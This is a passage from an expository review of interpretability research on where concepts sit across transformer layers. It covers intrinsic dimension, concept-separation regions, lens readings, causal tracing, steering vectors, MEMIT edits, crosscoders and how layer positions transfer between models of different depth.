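The middle layers also differ from the others in the overall shape of their states. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarises a study, led by Emily Cheng, that estimated the *intrinsic dimension* of the states in five language models. This is roughly the number of independent ways in which the states vary from one input to another. Although each state was a list of 4,096 numbers, the intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten, and it peaked in the middle layers. At the peak, probes recovered grammar and meaning better and surface details of the text less well. The peak was absent in untrained models and when trained models read random text.

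The states at the peak in one model could also predict those in another, but they couldn't predict the input vectors or the states in later layers. In the cross-model maps of Csordás and colleagues, shared inputs and outputs might explain much of the match. But if the middle states here matched only because they carried traces of the same input and output words, they should also have predicted both ends of the network. The result suggests that different models have something else in common in their middle layers.

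Skean and colleagues seem to report the opposite. In models that predict the next word, the variety of token states within a prompt falls in the middle layers. They measured variety as the entropy of the shares of total variation that lie in each direction. The two results concern different collections of states and measure different things. Suppose one direction carries 90% of the variation and 100 others share the remaining 10% equally. The entropy is 0.79, as low as if the states varied equally in about 2.2 directions, yet they vary in 101. A middle layer can therefore look compressed by one measure and rich by another. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) points out that studies of layers often use different measures, such as probes, similarity scores or geometric properties, so their "best layers" need not match.

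### How stable is a concept's position?

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, rejects the idea of a single best layer and divides the network into regions where a concept becomes easier to distinguish. To find them, Henry gave models sets of contrasting texts, such as credible and non-credible claims, and measured their separation at each layer:

$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert}{\sqrt{(v_A + v_B)/2}}$$

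Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average states for the two sets, and $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the total variances within them. If the averages are 6 apart and the typical spread is 3, the separation is 2. Each region runs from one low point of this curve to the next, with a peak in between.

In 35 models with up to 14 billion parameters, a concept had 2.2 regions on average. Multiple peaks are consistent with Bogdan's result for the 80-layer Llama, but the number of regions depends on what counts as a peak. For seven concepts in GPT-2 XL, lowering the minimum peak height from 10% to 0.5% of the maximum raised the total from 7 regions to 10. The breadth of the regions is also weak evidence, because the method assigns every layer to a region. For the concept of causation, a single region covers all 48 layers.

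The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, Henry, and warrants more caution than most of the work described here. Henry first released it in May 2026 and withdrew several of its claims in August. None of the seven predictions Henry published in advance has been confirmed. In the first version, the concept of credibility peaked at layer 29 in GPT-2 XL. The peak moved to layer 45 after Henry rebuilt the data with 250 pairs of texts for each concept.

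One failed prediction was that concepts would appear in a consistent order across models. Henry tested this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if a model has exactly the expected order and 0 if there is no relation. The median was 0.05 when Henry placed each concept at its highest-scoring region and 0.43 when Henry used the tallest peak instead. A later analysis with 17 concepts gave 0.40. Concepts may have a moderate tendency to appear in a common order, but a small change in method can make it disappear.

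Changing the texts also moves the peaks. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote all the pairs for the seven concepts. When Henry compared the results with those from pairs written by 14 models, the median shift in peak depth was 9.4 percentage points, or about 4.5 layers in a 48-layer model. Henry also acknowledges that separation divides by the variance in *all* directions, so a layer that adds unrelated information lowers the score even if a probe could still distinguish the two sets just as well.

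### When states turn into output words

The lens readings of Gurnee and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on what happens near the top of the network. In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the Jacobian lens returns mostly noise. From about 38% to 92% of the network's depth, it shows concepts that often persist over several tokens, including many that are neither in the input nor about to appear in the output. In the last few layers, it shows the next token instead.

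In one test, the researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence. At "ook" in "crookedly", the readings went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine", then "seven", and finally "edly", the rest of the word. The intermediate result came before the answer, as composition predicts, and the output came last, as refinement predicts.

The final switch to the next token is partly built into the method. Near the top, $J_l$ approaches the identity matrix, so the lens has to show the next token there. Only the depth at which the switch starts is informative. The lack of readable output in the early layers could also be a fault of the lens, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, so they looked for the same boundary without it. They replaced a country's input vector with a blend of two countries' vectors, for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences each. In the early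 layers, the state moved smoothly from one country to the other as they changed the blend. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed close to one country, then switched abruptly to the other. The model's state seems to become specific to one country at around that depth, although the information is available from the start.

Multilingual models show a similar pattern. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes work in which these models' states for different languages became more alike until about three-quarters of the depth and then less alike. One would expect this decline if late layers turn shared meanings into output, because a late state has to favour words of one language.

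These boundaries lie well above the midpoint, where Csordás and colleagues found the change in Llama 3.1 70B. The results needn't conflict, because a concept that is readable with the lens at 80% of the depth may have been in the stream since 40%, and the layers in between may have barely changed it. Abstract concepts can therefore remain readable far into the part of a network that mostly refines the prediction.

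### One fact, two groups of layers

Probes can't show which layers a model relies on for a fact. *Causal tracing*, a form of activation patching that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a more direct test. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should answer "Seattle". The researcher runs the prompt once normally, then again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle" to obscure the subject. The researcher then restores one internal state at a time from the normal run and measures how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

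In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found that restoring a state helped most at the last token of the subject, across a band of early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt, in later layers. Kowshik and Loftus describe a similar pattern in models reading prompts where a false statement competed with a known fact. Early layers held the fact mainly at the subject's position, and later layers brought the competing information together at the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

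Two groups of layers in sequence are consistent with composition, because the second group needs what the first retrieved. A wide band is weak evidence that many layers share the work, as in the functional groups described earlier. Suppose layer 10 alone writes the fact at the subject's last token, and attention doesn't collect it until layer 20. Restoring the residual stream there after any layer from 10 to 19 would then recover the answer, even though only layer 10 wrote the fact. To separate these cases, researchers have to restore the contributions of individual layers rather than the whole stream.

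### Choosing a layer for a probe or a steering vector

A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to make a model express a concept more, or subtract to make it express the concept less. Researchers often compute one by taking the average state for texts with the concept and subtracting the average for texts without it, at the layer where the two sets of states are furthest apart.

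The layer where separation peaks may not be the best place to take a concept's direction. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a companion to Henry's paper, reports that separation can peak while the direction is still rotating from layer to layer. Henry tried taking the direction just after the end of each region instead. This worked better than using the peak in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept (69%). But it beat a control matched for depth in only 53% of comparisons, which is not significantly better than chance. Most of the benefit seems to come from using a deeper layer, regardless of where the direction settles.

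The best layer for removing a concept varied by model family. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT, Henry found that deleting a concept's direction had about the same effect at any layer after the concept had formed, and that deleting it in late layers did the least damage to the rest of the model. In Qwen and Gemma, the choice of layer mattered more. These tests mostly measured how far apart the two sets of texts ended up in the model's final states. In a small pilot that measured next-word predictions instead, deleting the direction at a peak was no more effective than at a matched control layer.

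The direction used to represent a concept can matter more than the layer. Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors for Claude from its states just before it answered "Tell me about [concept]." They split each vector into a part made of lens directions, which had only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and used one part or the other to swap that item for another before Claude answered. With both parts scaled to the same strength, the lens part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while the remainder did so in 5%. A probe could therefore read a concept accurately from directions that have almost no influence on what the model reports.

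The right layer also depends on the behaviour. In another of their tests, Claude needed a concept's lens directions in earlier layers to avoid mentioning that concept, and in late layers to name it. It therefore makes sense to try a range of layers, choose one by its effect on the behaviour of interest, and measure the final result on new examples. A layer picked for the highest probe accuracy on a single set of texts may have scored highest by chance.

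Probing the residual stream is usually safer than probing a single sublayer's output. Bogdan found that in layers 40 to 70 of the 80-layer Llama, the attention sublayers alternated between outputs with a lot of information about relations and analogies and outputs with little. Which layers had more information stayed largely the same across tests. A researcher who probed only every second attention sublayer could easily miss the concept.

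### Changing several layers at once

If many layers contribute to a fact, changing one leaves the contributions of the others in place. Suppose ten layers each add 1 to the score of "Seattle". Silencing one layer still leaves a total of 9. To cancel the total by itself, one layer would have to add −9 instead of 1, a change of 10, whereas all ten layers together could cancel it with a change of 1 each.

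MEMIT, a method that Meng and colleagues developed for inserting new facts, spreads the change in this way. It first finds a state $z$ at layer $L$, the last of the layers it will edit, that would make the model give the new answer. It then adjusts the MLP weights from the lowest layer of the group upwards. At layer $l$, the target is to write

$$\frac{z - h_L}{L - l + 1}$$

where $h_L$ is the state the model currently reaches. With five layers, the first covers a fifth of the gap, the second a quarter of what remains, and the last all that is left, so each covers an equal share. If the gap has length 5, each layer writes an extra vector of length 1. The squared lengths add up to 5, compared with 25 if one layer did everything. Smaller changes to each layer should interfere less with the other facts stored there.

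Spreading an edit across layers has a second advantage, because later layers can rebuild what an edit at one layer removed or was supposed to leave out. In the test above, the larger part of each concept vector occasionally changed Claude's answer, although it contained no lens directions. This effect disappeared when the researchers held the relevant lens coordinates at their normal values in every layer, so later layers had evidently been converting the injected information into lens form.

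Temporary edits also work better when they cover more layers. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten strongest lens directions at each token, excluding likely next words, over narrower and wider bands of layers. Deleting them over the widest band reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from near perfect to near zero. Even an edit to many layers doesn't always work. They swapped one concept for another, such as France for China, at every token over a band of middle layers, and then asked for the capital, language or continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the model gave the answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. The swap worked best for countries and worst for numbers, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in directions the lens doesn't capture.

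### Following a feature through the layers

A concept can stay in the residual stream while its direction changes. If it rotates by 10 degrees at each layer, the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers is 0.98, but after nine layers the direction is perpendicular to where it started. A probe from the first layer would then fail, although the concept is still present. Henry compared the directions at the shallow and deep peaks of the same concept in 34 cases. The average cosine similarity for each concept was between 0.12 and 0.41, higher than the 0.02 expected by chance but far from 1. The data couldn't show whether one feature had gradually rotated or the model had two different features for the same concept.

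Two tools are designed for this problem, and both extend the *sparse autoencoder*, which describes a state as the sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A *multi-layer sparse autoencoder* uses one dictionary for the states of every layer. It can follow a feature that keeps its direction, but it may count a rotated feature as a new one. A *crosscoder* reads several layers together and gives each feature a separate direction in each of them:

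$$h_l \approx b_l + \sum_i f_i\, d_{i,l}$$

The strength $f_i$ of feature $i$ is the same at every layer, but its direction $d_{i,l}$ can change. The length of $d_{i,l}$ shows how strongly the feature is represented at layer $l$. A feature with long directions from layer 15 to layer 40 would span that whole range, even if its direction rotated a lot between layers.

A crosscoder can also merge separate features into one. If the model always activates "Texas" a few layers after "Dallas", a crosscoder could describe them as a single feature that persists across layers, although the model computes "Texas" from "Dallas". The cross-layer transcoders discussed earlier can hide intermediate steps in a similar way. One check is to delete the feature's direction at a low layer and see whether the feature reappears in later layers. If it does, those layers can compute it without the deleted direction.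 If it doesn't, they were only carrying the feature or computing from it. To tell which, the researcher also has to test whether the layers in between write anything that the later direction depends on.

### From 28 layers to 48

Suppose a probe for a concept works best after layer 10 of a 28-layer model, and someone wants to find the same concept in a 48-layer model from the same family. A strict hierarchy predicts layer 10 again. If the larger model is a stretched version of the smaller one, the estimate is

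$$\frac{10}{28} \times 48 \approx 17$$

Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 14B have these depths, and Csordás and colleagues found that the two models' states matched best at the same relative depth, which favours layer 17.

The effective-depth figures of Hu and colleagues show how accurate such a conversion can be. In the instruction-trained 1.5B model, the cosine similarity turns positive at layer 16 on HellaSwag and layer 20 on GSM8K. After adjusting for their numbering of layers from zero, the same fractions of the 14B model's depth correspond to layers 28 and 35. The measured values were 27 and 32, so the conversion was off by one layer on HellaSwag and three on GSM8K.

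An individual concept is harder to place than this general change in behaviour. Each layer of the smaller model corresponds to 1.7 layers of the larger one, so even a perfect match would leave some uncertainty. Henry found a shift of 9.4 percentage points when the texts changed, which adds about 4.5 layers of uncertainty in either direction. A reasonable search would start with layers 12 to 22 and include layer 10 to test the hierarchical prediction.

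The conversion also assumes that all layers stretch equally. Liu and colleagues found that the first and last layers make similarly large changes in models of different depths, so a concept that forms in the first layer or two may still form there in a model of another depth. According to Kowshik and Loftus, better models reach the high-dimensional phase earlier, so the estimate would be too high for a stronger model.

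A larger model can also have two peaks where the smaller one has one. In Bogdan's 28-layer Llama, relations between objects were easiest to read around layers 10 and 11. The same relative depth in an 80-layer model is layers 29 to 31, which is inside the larger model's second peak. But converting by relative depth would miss the first peak, at layers 12 to 16, which is much closer to the original layer numbers. A researcher who looked only near layer 30 would find the concept and might wrongly conclude that earlier layers had not represented it.
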